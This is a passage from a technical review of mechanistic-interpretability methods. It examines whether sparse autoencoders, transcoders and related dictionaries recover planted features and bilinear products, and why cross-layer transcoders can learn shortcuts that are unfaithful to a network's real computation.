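In the third version, three quarters of the inputs contained only a shape or only a colour. On these inputs, the planted dictionary needs one latent and the diagonal dictionary needs two, so their average penalties over all inputs become 0.63 and 0.77. The planted dictionary now has the lower loss, and by this calculation it would whenever more than about 22 percent of inputs contain a single feature. The trained SAEs found the planted directions more often, but not reliably. The remaining failures are probably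 due to optimisation problems, which may be worse in two dimensions than in larger models.

Planted products are especially prone to this problem because a product is nonzero only when both its parents are active. To help the SAE find the parents, an experimenter should include many inputs on which each parent is active without the other.

### Good reconstruction with almost no recovery

The 2022 experiment had only twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 or more times as many latents as dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested SAEs on 3,200 random directions planted in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per input. Each SAE had the advantage of settings that matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

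The comparison covers four sparse autoencoder (SAE) architectures. TopK keeps the 20 largest activations for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the number kept can vary between inputs. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each input several times, using larger and larger portions of its dictionary, which encourages it to put common features first.

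When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

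This setting is difficult because of interference. Each active feature adds an error of about 0.1 to the reading of any other feature, so 20 active features produce a typical error of about 0.45. About 40 of the roughly 3,180 absent features would then have readings above 1, the strength of a typical active feature, by chance. Even an SAE with the planted dictionary would often select the wrong latents if its encoder read along the planted directions.

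A sparse code can also reconstruct well from directions unrelated to the planted ones. Suppose a search starts with 3,200 random latents and repeatedly picks the one closest to the unexplained part of the vector. The best match has a cosine of about 0.36, so the first pick removes about 13 percent of the squared length. If later picks do as well, only about 6 percent remains after 20. An SAE's one-layer encoder cannot search this way, but the calculation shows that a limit of 20 latents in 100 dimensions does not by itself force a dictionary to recover the planted directions.

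In a more realistic version of the test, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 percent. All four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent. Reconstruction could still be good because the most frequent 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all activity.

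The same distribution gives a rough estimate of how frequent a feature had to be for an SAE to recover it. If each SAE recovered exactly the most frequent features, the cutoff was about 3 percent of inputs for the three weaker architectures and 0.1 percent for TopK. The product from the earlier example is nonzero on 0.25 percent of inputs, so only TopK would have been likely to find it in this setting. The cutoffs would change with the dimension, the number of active features and the length of training.

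### Hierarchy and correlation at a larger scale

Korznikov and colleagues' features were independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built more structure into their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, where each feature has up to four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. A separate mechanism makes some features more likely to occur together.

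Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE architectures with 4,096 latents each, at sparsity levels from 15 to 45 active latents per input. Matryoshka SAEs matched the planted directions best and had the best F1 for detecting when features were active, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. But their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect most of these features more accurately than the SAEs did.

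No single sparsity level is best for every kind of recovery. Allowing more latents to fire increased recall and lowered precision. Chanin's audit found that F1 and MCC also respond differently to sparsity, so an experimenter who picks the level that best recovers the planted directions may end up with latents that fire on too many inputs. Varying the planted strengths more improved the match between directions for every SAE but lowered F1, because weak activations became hard to tell from interference.

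Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased interference by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping 25 latents active. The other SAEs explained less of the variance as interference rose, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their directions and F1 got worse. The random-dictionary calculation, which also picks latents one at a time, gives the same trend in explained variance. With 4,096 random latents, 25 picks would explain just under 40 percent of the variance in 768 dimensions but about three quarters in 256.

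### Zero loss without recovery

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a theoretical account of such failures. It treats SAEs, transcoders and related methods as one problem, in which a dictionary has to predict a target vector from an input vector. It also assumes that features are so sparse that inputs with more than one active feature hardly matter. The loss is then approximately zero exactly when

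$$w_r^d = W_D\,\sigma(W_E\, w_p^d) \quad \text{for every feature } d,$$

where $w_p^d$ and $w_r^d$ are the feature's directions in the input and the target. In other words, each feature on its own must produce the right output, but nothing requires it to have its own latent. If there are more latents than features, many different dictionaries meet the condition.

A small example has two perpendicular features, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$, and three latents with the directions

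$$g_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad g_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1), \qquad g_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1, 1).$$

Each latent uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder. Feature 1 activates $g_1$ and $g_2$ at strength 0.71, and their contributions add up to $(1, 0)$. Feature 2 activates $g_1$ and $g_3$, whose contributions add up to $(0, 1)$. The reconstruction error is zero, but no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature.

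This dictionary uses two latents for each feature when one would be enough, so a limit of one active latent would rule it out. The result is therefore compatible with Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, which applies only to dictionaries with a strict limit on the number of active entries. Non-identifiability is mainly a problem when the sparsity constraint is loose.

Training can also get stuck at solutions with positive loss. In one of the paper's examples, one latent fires for each of two features and outputs their average, while a second latent never fires. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can reduce the loss, and the second latent receives no training signal.

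To reduce the ambiguity, the paper proposes feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls the first $k$ latents towards known directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(\|e_i - \tilde w_p^{(i)}\|^2 + \|g_i - \tilde w_r^{(i)}\|^2\big).$$

Here $e_i$ and $g_i$ are the read and write directions of latent $i$, and the vectors with tildes are the anchors. The paper tests this on its Linear Representation Bench, which has 1,000 planted features in 768 dimensions, with about 10 active at a time. The dictionaries have 16,000 latents. The scores below compare read directions with the planted features.

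| Method | Features recovered | With anchoring | Active latents per input, without anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 2,787 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 1,572 |
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 87.6% | 54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 89.4% | 65 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 83.7% | 87.3% | 59 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% | 51 |

The anchors in this test are planted directions, so the method is given some of the features it is supposed to find. A TopK SAE already recovers 85 percent of features, so about 15 of every 100 randomly chosen anchors would be directions it had missed. Supplying these accounts for some of the improvement, and the rest would have to come from better recovery of the other features. For a real network, a researcher would need a reliable source of anchors. The paper uses the average vectors of labelled groups, such as all images of one class.

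The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs probably failed more because of their settings than their architecture. They had thousands of active latents for about 10 active features, so they were hardly sparse, like the under-penalized SAEs in the 2022 experiment. BatchTopK's success also qualifies Korznikov and colleagues' explanation of why it failed on their data, because it shows that letting the number of active latents vary does not prevent recovery when the features are easier to tell apart.

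A simple measure of difficulty is the typical error that $K$ active features of equal strength cause in $d$ dimensions, which is about $\sqrt{K/d}$ for random directions.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | $\sqrt{K/d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Representation Bench | 1,000 | 768 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 |
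| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 |

SAEs with suitable settings did well on the two tests with the least interference, and most architectures failed on the test with the most interference. The tests differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough guide. But an experimenter who builds a planted bilinear model should keep the interference between input features low at first, because otherwise an SAE may fail for reasons unrelated to the products.

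The theory provides little information about products because its approximate loss counts only inputs with a single active feature, on which the product of two different features is always zero. The benchmark does not test the transcoder on products either, since the transcoder's input and target contain the same features at the same strengths.

### What happens to a product

An SAE trained on the outputs of a planted bilinear layer may recover the output directions $u_k$ perfectly without showing that the layer multiplied features, or which ones. Each output is a sum of terms $a_i a_j u_k$, which has the same form as a sum of ordinary features with directions $u_k$. If feature strengths are 0 or 1, a layer that copied one rare input feature to $u_k$ would give the same outputs.

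In a transformer, the MLP's output is added to its input, so the vector after the layer can contain the parents as well as the product. With perpendicular directions, one planted pair gives

$$v = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_1 a_2 u.$$

A dictionary with the latents $d_1$, $d_2$ and $u$ reconstructs this exactly. If both features are active at strength 1, it uses three latents, for a penalty of 3. Replacing $u$ with the merged direction

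$$m = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + u}{\sqrt3}$$

gives another exact dictionary, which needs only $m$ for this input, at a penalty of √3, or about 1.73. Inputs with a single active feature cost the same in both. The SAE loss therefore favours the merged dictionary, although $m$ has a cosine of only 0.58 with the planted output direction.

An ordinary encoder can implement this solution when strengths are 0 or 1. The latent for feature 1 has encoder direction $d_1 - u$, so it outputs 1 when feature 1 is active alone and 0 when both features are active. The two parent latents are therefore inactive on exactly the inputs where the layer multiplies their features, and an analyst who looked for them among the latents that fire with the product would find neither. With graded strengths below 1, the parent latents stay active but become weaker, and the merged dictionary still has the lower penalty.

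Even if an SAE learns $d_1$, $d_2$ and $u$ correctly, its decoder only adds them up, so the SAE does not represent the third activation as the product of the other two. The latent for $u$ fires only when the other two do, but so would the latent for any feature that happens to occur only when both are present. If the features vary in strength, an analyst could get better evidence by checking whether the third activation equals the product of the other two.

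SynthSAEBench comes close to planting a product of two features. When a child feature is active, its strength is a random number multiplied by the parent's strength relative to its average. Only the second factor comes from a feature. The benchmark scores whether an SAE finds the directions of parent and child and detects when they are active, but not whether it identifies that the parent's strength scales the child's.

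### A decoder that multiplies latents

An SAE could represent products if its decoder were able to multiply latents. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, illustrate the need for this with the word "Starbucks". An additive decoder can give the word its own latent or describe it as "star" plus "coffee", but the sum would be the same for a text that merely mentions a star and some coffee. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder and adds products of two and three latents to the decoder:

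$$\hat x = b + Az + \lambda_2\, B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3\, \Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z).$$

Here $z$ is the vector of latent activations, $z \otimes z$ contains all their pairwise products, and each column of $B$ is the output vector for one pair. If $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are zero, the model is an ordinary SAE.

A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own output vector. PolySAE therefore computes a small number of weighted sums of the latents, squares them and assigns an output vector to each square. In the experiments, using more than 64 squares did not improve reconstruction.

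On the planted vector $v$ above, a PolySAE could use one latent for each parent and produce $a_1 a_2 u$ in the decoder. With graded strengths, it would need two active latents instead of the three an SAE needs, and the parents of $u$ would be explicit in $B$. A product is a difference of two squares, so it uses two of the decoder's squares, and with 64 squares the decoder can represent at most 32 products of separate pairs exactly. A planted layer with hundreds of products would need a larger decoder. The method also cannot work on the MLP's output alone, because its linear encoder cannot read parents that are absent from the vector.

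Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The F1 score for detecting a concept from its single most relevant latent rose by about 8 percentage points on average, with similar reconstruction error. They also checked whether the interaction weights merely reflect how often latents fire together. The weights' correlation with joint firing was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's activations.

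That comparison is somewhat uneven, because joint firing directly affects a covariance of activations but not a set of decoder weights. The low correlation shows that PolySAE's interactions are not just a list of common pairs, but not that the language model multiplies those pairs, since the decoder would use any product that improves reconstruction. PolySAE could also give a product its own latent, as an ordinary SAE does. Planted products could show whether training produces an interaction or a separate latent, but the main experiments contain none.

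### Latents that are themselves products

Bilinear autoencoders put the multiplication in the encoder instead. In the version of Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent is the product of two linear readings,

$$f_j = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x),$$

which is exactly what a hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes. Their aim was to find concepts that occupy curved surfaces or clusters in activation space, which a single direction cannot describe. Instead of reconstructing $x$, the autoencoder reconstructs the matrix $xx^{\top}$, which contains the products of all pairs of coordinates. In 1,024 dimensions this matrix has about a million entries, but a rearrangement of the squared error avoids having to compute them all.

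Despite the resemblance, the latents need not match a layer's planted interactions. For an input built from planted features, the target is

$$xx^{\top} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, d_i d_j^{\top}.$$

If features 1, 2 and 3 are all active at strength 1, the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3) contribute equally to this matrix. The layer may multiply only features 1 and 2, but the autoencoder is trained without the layer's weights or output. It learns which products help describe the inputs, and that depends on how the features occur together.

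In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) compare three kinds of quadratic latent. An atomic latent squares a single linear function of its input, so it cannot represent the product of two different features. A composite latent adds and subtracts a few such squares, which is enough to represent a product. An unrestricted latent can combine any number of squares. On the 0.8-billion-parameter language model Qwen 3.5, unrestricted latents reconstructed activations best and atomic latents worst.

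The individual latents were unstable, agreeing by only 15 to 50 percent between autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties, while the overall reconstruction maps agreed by more than 90 percent when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on which decomposition is true and more on which is interpretable. A planted model has a true decomposition by construction, so an experimenter could check whether the more interpretable latents are also closer to it.

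The main experiments on bilinear autoencoders and PolySAE use language models and plant no products. PolySAE would be the simpler of the two to test on planted products. An experimenter could train it on the sum of a planted layer's input and output, match its latents to the planted features, and apply the interaction precision and recall from the previous section to the columns of $B$. With a bilinear autoencoder trained on the inputs, the experimenter would also have to use the layer's weights to determine which of the learned products the layer computes.

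## Transcoders on networks whose computation is known

A transcoder can reproduce a product of 0-or-1 features exactly with one ReLU latent, but can only approximate a product of graded features. It helps to know how close that approximation can be before asking whether training finds the planted products.

### Imitating a product with ReLU latents

For strengths between 0 and 1, the output of the single latent $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is too low, by

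$$x_1 x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = \begin{cases} x_1 x_2 & \text{if } x_1 + x_2 \le 1, \\ (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The error is largest at (0.5, 0.5), where the product is 0.25 and the latent is zero. If both features are active with independent strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the latent is zero on half of the inputs and explains about 77 percent of the product's variance.

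Three latents do much better:

$$x_1 x_2 \approx \tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)\big].$$

The largest error is now 0.0625, and the explained variance is almost 99 percent. A similar construction with 20 latents reduces the largest error to 0.0025. No finite number of latents can reproduce the product exactly, because a sum of ReLUs is piecewise linear and the graph of a product is curved.

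The extra latents increase the sparsity penalty. Whenever feature 1 is active alone, $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ both fire and cancel, so the transcoder uses two latents to output zero. Suppose each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the other, and training adds a fixed penalty for every active latent. A single latent then has a lower total loss than either no latents or the three above, for any penalty between about 0.0003 and 0.2. Over most of that range, a transcoder would probably represent the product as if it were an AND. This error does not appear in a toy model with Boolean features, so transcoders look better there than they would on graded products.

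Strengths that can be negative scatter a product over more latents. If both features are +1 or −1 when active, then

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)\big].$$

This is exact, and only one latent fires on any input where both features are active. But each latent covers one of the four sign combinations, so an analyst would have to group four latents to find one planted interaction.

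In all these formulas, the latents that detect the pair read along a sum or difference of the planted directions. For perpendicular features, these are also the eigenvector directions of the interaction matrix, whose cosine with either planted direction is only 0.71. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, derive a similar direction for the gated MLPs of language models. When the gate reading $g$ is large and positive, a gated neuron nearly equals the bilinear product $g\,u$, where $u$ is its other reading, and its gradient is roughly

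$$u\, w_{\text{gate}} + g\, w_{\text{up}}.$$

If the two readings are about the same size, this gradient points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. The average directions in a sample of 300 neurons from Gemma 3 4B roughly matched this. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units with one read direction each, which makes them comparable with transcoder latents. A bilinear unit has to be split into four, because it has no gate to shut it off when $g$ is negative.

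An experimenter who matched a transcoder's read directions to single planted features would count a good AND latent as a miss. The interaction measure for planted triples avoids this if the experimenter evaluates it along the planted directions. For the single latent it gives

$$\text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(1 - 1) + \text{ReLU}(-1) = 1,$$

the same as for a true product. With both features at strength 0.5 it gives 0 instead of 0.25, so repeating the measurement at several strengths separates a product from an AND.

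### A latent for something the network does not do

Even when ReLU latents can represent a layer exactly, training may produce different ones. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely a replacement's mechanisms match those of the original. They warn that a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function, with large errors on other inputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) presents a case in which a single-layer transcoder learns a different mechanism from the known one, though it describes its results as very preliminary.

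The layer in this toy model computes the absolute value of each input coordinate as $\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Each coordinate is usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the expected latents, one for each sign of each coordinate. Olah used a sparsity penalty that levels off as a latent grows more active, because the standard penalty on total activation led the transcoder to use spare latents as duplicates.

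Olah then replaced 5 percent of the inputs with copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned an additional latent that contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ set its slope and threshold. This latent detects $p$ and writes $p$. The latents for the first three coordinates changed too, so that they no longer fired on the repeated point. One way to achieve this would be $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$, which equals a positive $x_1$ when the other two coordinates are zero, but is zero at $p$. The original layer does not treat $p$ differently from any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer had not.

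A transcoder learns such a latent only if the point recurs in its training data and training rewards sparsity. At $p$, the true mechanism uses three latents and the memorised version uses one, so memorising $p$ lowers the expected sparsity penalty in proportion to how often $p$ occurs times the penalty's weight. Olah varied both and found that the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

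To measure memorisation, Olah takes the vector $y_f(p)$ that latent $f$ writes at $p$ and computes

$$m(f, p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(y_f(p) \cdot \hat p - \max_{j \le 3}\, y_f(p) \cdot e_j\Big),$$

where $\hat p$ is $p$ scaled to length one and $e_j$ is the direction of coordinate $j$. An ordinary latent that writes (1, 0, 0) on the first three coordinates has a dot product of 0.58 with $\hat p$ and 1 with $e_1$, so its score is 0. A latent that writes (1, 1, 1) scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. The total over all latents is the transcoder's score. Olah calls this definition crude, and it works only because the experimenter knows which point to look for.

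Training a transcoder for sparsity can also favor merging planted products into one latent. Suppose a layer multiplies features 1 and 2 into one output and features 3 and 4 into another, and all four features often occur together at strength 1. One latent for the whole combination can then produce both outputs, whereas representing the products separately takes two. Experimenters should therefore sample the pairs independently at first and add a recurring combination later to test for merging.

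### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy relies on the layer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives. At $p$, each of the first three outputs of the true layer depends only on its own input, so this block of the Jacobian is the identity matrix. The memorising latent makes every output depend equally on all three inputs:

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \lambda \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

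The outputs at $p$ are identical, but the cosine similarity between these two matrices is only 0.58.

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing the full matrices for a large model would be very expensive, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and penalizes

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2.$$

If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, this equals the full squared difference on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three affected coordinates remained slightly rotated.

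A transcoder can also reduce the penalty without becoming more faithful. A latent with very large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active, and so add little to a penalty on total activation, while still contributing a large derivative. The penalty that levels off makes this less effective because it penalizes weak and strong activity more equally.

Superposition is a reason for a transcoder not to match the layer's Jacobian perfectly. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. A transcoder that reproduced the small components would be modelling interference. With planted features, the experimenter can compute the derivatives of the intended products separately from those of the actual layer, and check which the transcoder's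 derivatives resemble more closely.

Bilinear layers pose another difficulty, because a product can have a nonzero derivative where its output is zero. When feature 1 is active at strength $a$ and feature 2 is absent, $x_1 x_2$ has derivatives $(0, a)$, while the AND latent has derivatives $(0, 0)$. The three-latent approximation has derivatives $(0, 1/2)$, which are right on average if strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but only because two latents that cancel are both active. Jacobian matching would therefore favour latents that the sparsity penalty discourages. In the absolute-value toy, by contrast, the true mechanism has the right derivatives without any latents firing to produce zero. It is an open question whether Jacobian matching helps on planted products or mainly makes the dictionary denser.

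### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

As Olah notes, an ordinary transcoder can depart only so far from the original computation, because it must reproduce each layer's output after a single nonlinearity. A cross-layer transcoder can depart further because its early latents can write directly to later layers. A latent that reads the input can therefore supply the result of a computation that the network performs in two steps.

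*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, demonstrates this on a network with hand-set weights. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

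If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, then $e = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1),$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the running vector, so there is no superposition to complicate the result.

The cross-layer transcoder in this experiment had 32 latents per layer and was trained on the activations for all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, no second-layer latent fired. Eight first-layer latents instead reproduced both layers' outputs as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and set the intermediate values and the final output directly. Each of the other four detected one way for an XOR to be false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. An analyst who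 read the circuit from this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second layer's output is computed directly from the inputs, when the network computes it from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

Separate transcoders for the two layers also reconstructed everything perfectly. The second layer's transcoder read only the four intermediate values and, like the neuron it replaced, fired on exactly the inputs for which the expression is true.

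The shortcut is attractive because it needs fewer active units. In a copy of the network's own five neurons, three are active on the four inputs where both XORs are true, one is active on the eight inputs where only one XOR is true, and none is active on the remaining four, for an average of 1.25. A table with one first-layer latent for each of the twelve inputs that produce any output averages only 0.75. Separate transcoders could also memorise these inputs with the same table in the first layer, but they would still need a latent in the second, which raises the average to 1.

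The sparsity penalty applies only to latents that fire, so a lookup table can have many latents without a larger penalty. Shallow networks often need many more units than deep ones. If the network combined ten XORs instead of two, a table with one latent per true input would need 1,024 latents for those inputs alone, while the network would need 21 neurons. Once a latent fires in the first layer, having it write to later layers as well adds almost nothing to the penalty. In a TopK cross-layer transcoder, which limits only the number of active latents, the additional writing does not count toward the limit.

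The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use does depend on how much a latent writes. For latent $i$ in layer $\ell$ it is

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\big),$$

where the norm covers the latent's write vectors for all layers joined into one long vector. If a latent writes vectors of length one to $N$ layers, this norm is $\sqrt N$ rather than $N$. The tanh function reduces the extra cost further. When $c\,a = 2$, a latent that writes to one layer costs 0.964 (in units of $\lambda$) and one that writes to two layers costs 0.993. A separate latent for the second layer would cost another 0.964.

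The paper suggests, but does not test, computing a separate norm for each layer and summing them, so that writing to $N$ layers would be penalized about as much as using $N$ separate latents. By the same calculation, the tanh would still remove most of the difference, because $\tanh(4)$ is only 0.999. In an online discussion of the work, someone who had tried summed norms on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to a few nearby layers. This would reduce long jumps but still allow a shortcut like the one in this toy model, where the layers are adjacent.

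Sixteen inputs are few enough to memorise, and the paper acknowledges that lookup tables may be infeasible in higher dimensions. It also presents indirect evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, discussed in a later section. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in a language model. Their per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other over several layers when the model was given an analogy about capital cities. Their cross-layer transcoder did not show this interaction, and they wrote that the cross-layer transcoder would be unfaithful if the model really works that way.

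### Whether correct outputs are enough

One reader objected that the toy model needed a further test because the experiment had used only the 16 Boolean inputs. In this reader's view, faithfulness matters because an unfaithful replacement makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The obvious check was to give both networks values between −1 and +1 and compare their outputs.

Georg Lange, who trained the transcoders, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data but considered faithfulness the stronger requirement. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly while computing the answer differently, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. The reader replied that unfaithfulness mattered only insofar as it led to wrong predictions.

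The toy network itself provides a good example for Lange's side. A shortcut with four ReLU latents is

$$\begin{aligned} i' = {} & \text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3) + \text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3) \\ & + \text{ReLU}(b - a + c - d - 3) + \text{ReLU}(b - a - c + d - 3). \end{aligned}$$

The shortcut equals $i$ on all 16 Boolean inputs, and also on every input with values between −1 and +1. In this range, $i$ is positive only if both differences, $a - b$ and $c - d$, exceed 1 in magnitude. The two ReLU steps then reduce to the sum of those magnitudes minus 3, which is what the matching shortcut latent computes. The reader's check would therefore not expose this shortcut. The trained transcoder used a different activation function and different weights, so it might well have failed the same check.

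The network and the shortcut do differ on inputs outside the range. At $a = 2$, $b = -1$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0$, the network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.5. A more direct test is to set $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero after the first layer. The network's final output then drops to zero, while the shortcut's does not change because it never uses those values.

Erasing the intermediate values from the running vector also narrows the disagreement, because it gives the second layer an unfamiliar input. A definition based on behaviour would count the shortcut as unfaithful if it covered such interventions, but not if it covered only new inputs to the whole network. The difference between the shortcut and the original computation matters to an analyst who wants to predict the effects of editing a model, even if it never shows in ordinary outputs.

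Another commenter suggested that a faithful cross-layer transcoder with a single active layer might be possible in this task, since one MLP can compute the whole function. Lange disagreed because the original network performs two separate steps. Lange thus treated the order of steps as part of the mechanism, which fits the use of "faithful" here to mean computing the output by the same steps as the original network.

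Olah separates faithfulness from simplicity. Many latents could approximate one curved or multidimensional feature accurately and still be hard to understand. The three-latent version of a product does not fit clearly under either concern, because it tracks the layer's outputs and, roughly, its derivatives, but replaces one multiplication with additions and thresholds that the layer does not perform.

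### Carrying the tests over to planted products

For inputs of +1 and −1, XOR is itself a product in disguise, because $a \text{ XOR } b$ equals $(1 - ab)/2$. The Boolean toy therefore has a bilinear version with planted interactions:

$$i = \frac{1 - ab}{2} \cdot \frac{1 - cd}{2}.$$

Two bilinear units in the first layer compute $ab$ and $cd$, and one unit with biases in the second layer multiplies the two factors. On the 16 Boolean inputs, this network's final output matches the ReLU version's, so a cross-layer transcoder could learn the same shortcut. The shortcut would no longer match on graded inputs, so the reader's check would work on this network. For example, at $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -0.5$, the bilinear network outputs 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, while the four ReLU latents all output zero.

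However, separate transcoders for each layer would also make errors on graded inputs because their latents are ReLUs, so a wrong output would not by itself show that a transcoder had skipped a step. The experimenter would also need to erase the intermediate products and compare how the final output changes in the network and in the replacement.

Latents that each multiply two linear readings of the input, like those in Dooms and Gauderis's bilinear autoencoders, could remove the approximation error if trained to predict a layer's output. A single latent of this kind can represent a planted product exactly at every strength. It would need a cutoff to be sparse, because interference usually makes both readings nonzero.

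An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests that a replacement layer with the right kind of unit does not necessarily find the right units. They trained new gated layers to reproduce the input-output behaviour of a 10,240-neuron gated layer from Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma layer is closer to a planted bilinear layer than the ReLU toys are, although its neurons were learned in language-model training, not planted. They counted an original neuron as recovered if a new neuron had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with it in both its read and write directions.

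| Neurons in the new layer | Original neurons recovered |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The widest new layer could in principle have copied the original exactly, and it left only 2.3 percent of the output variance unexplained. But it failed to recover more than a quarter of the original neurons at this threshold, and nearly half at a threshold of 0.9. The layer with 1,280 neurons recovered almost none of them, but still left only 15.2 percent of the variance unexplained. Neurons with more total activity were more likely to be recovered, especially by the narrow layers, so a rare planted product would also be harder to recover.

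Other neurons reproduced the effects of some of the missing neurons. For example, one original neuron fires on an opening bracket that begins an aside. In the layer with 2,560 neurons, no new neuron resembled it, and the one that detected a similar bracket wrote in the wrong direction. A neuron for em dashes supplied most of the missing effect because it pushed the output the right way on many of the same tokens. This substitution would raise a score based on outputs but not an interaction score on planted triples.

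These experiments used no sparsity penalty, so they do not show how a sparse transcoder with product latents would perform. Some evidence suggests that predicting a layer's output helps. In a comparison described in the section on language models with known units, a transcoder came closer than an SAE to the known units of *Sparse Transformer*. But no published study appears to have trained a transcoder on a planted bilinear layer, with either ReLU or product latents.

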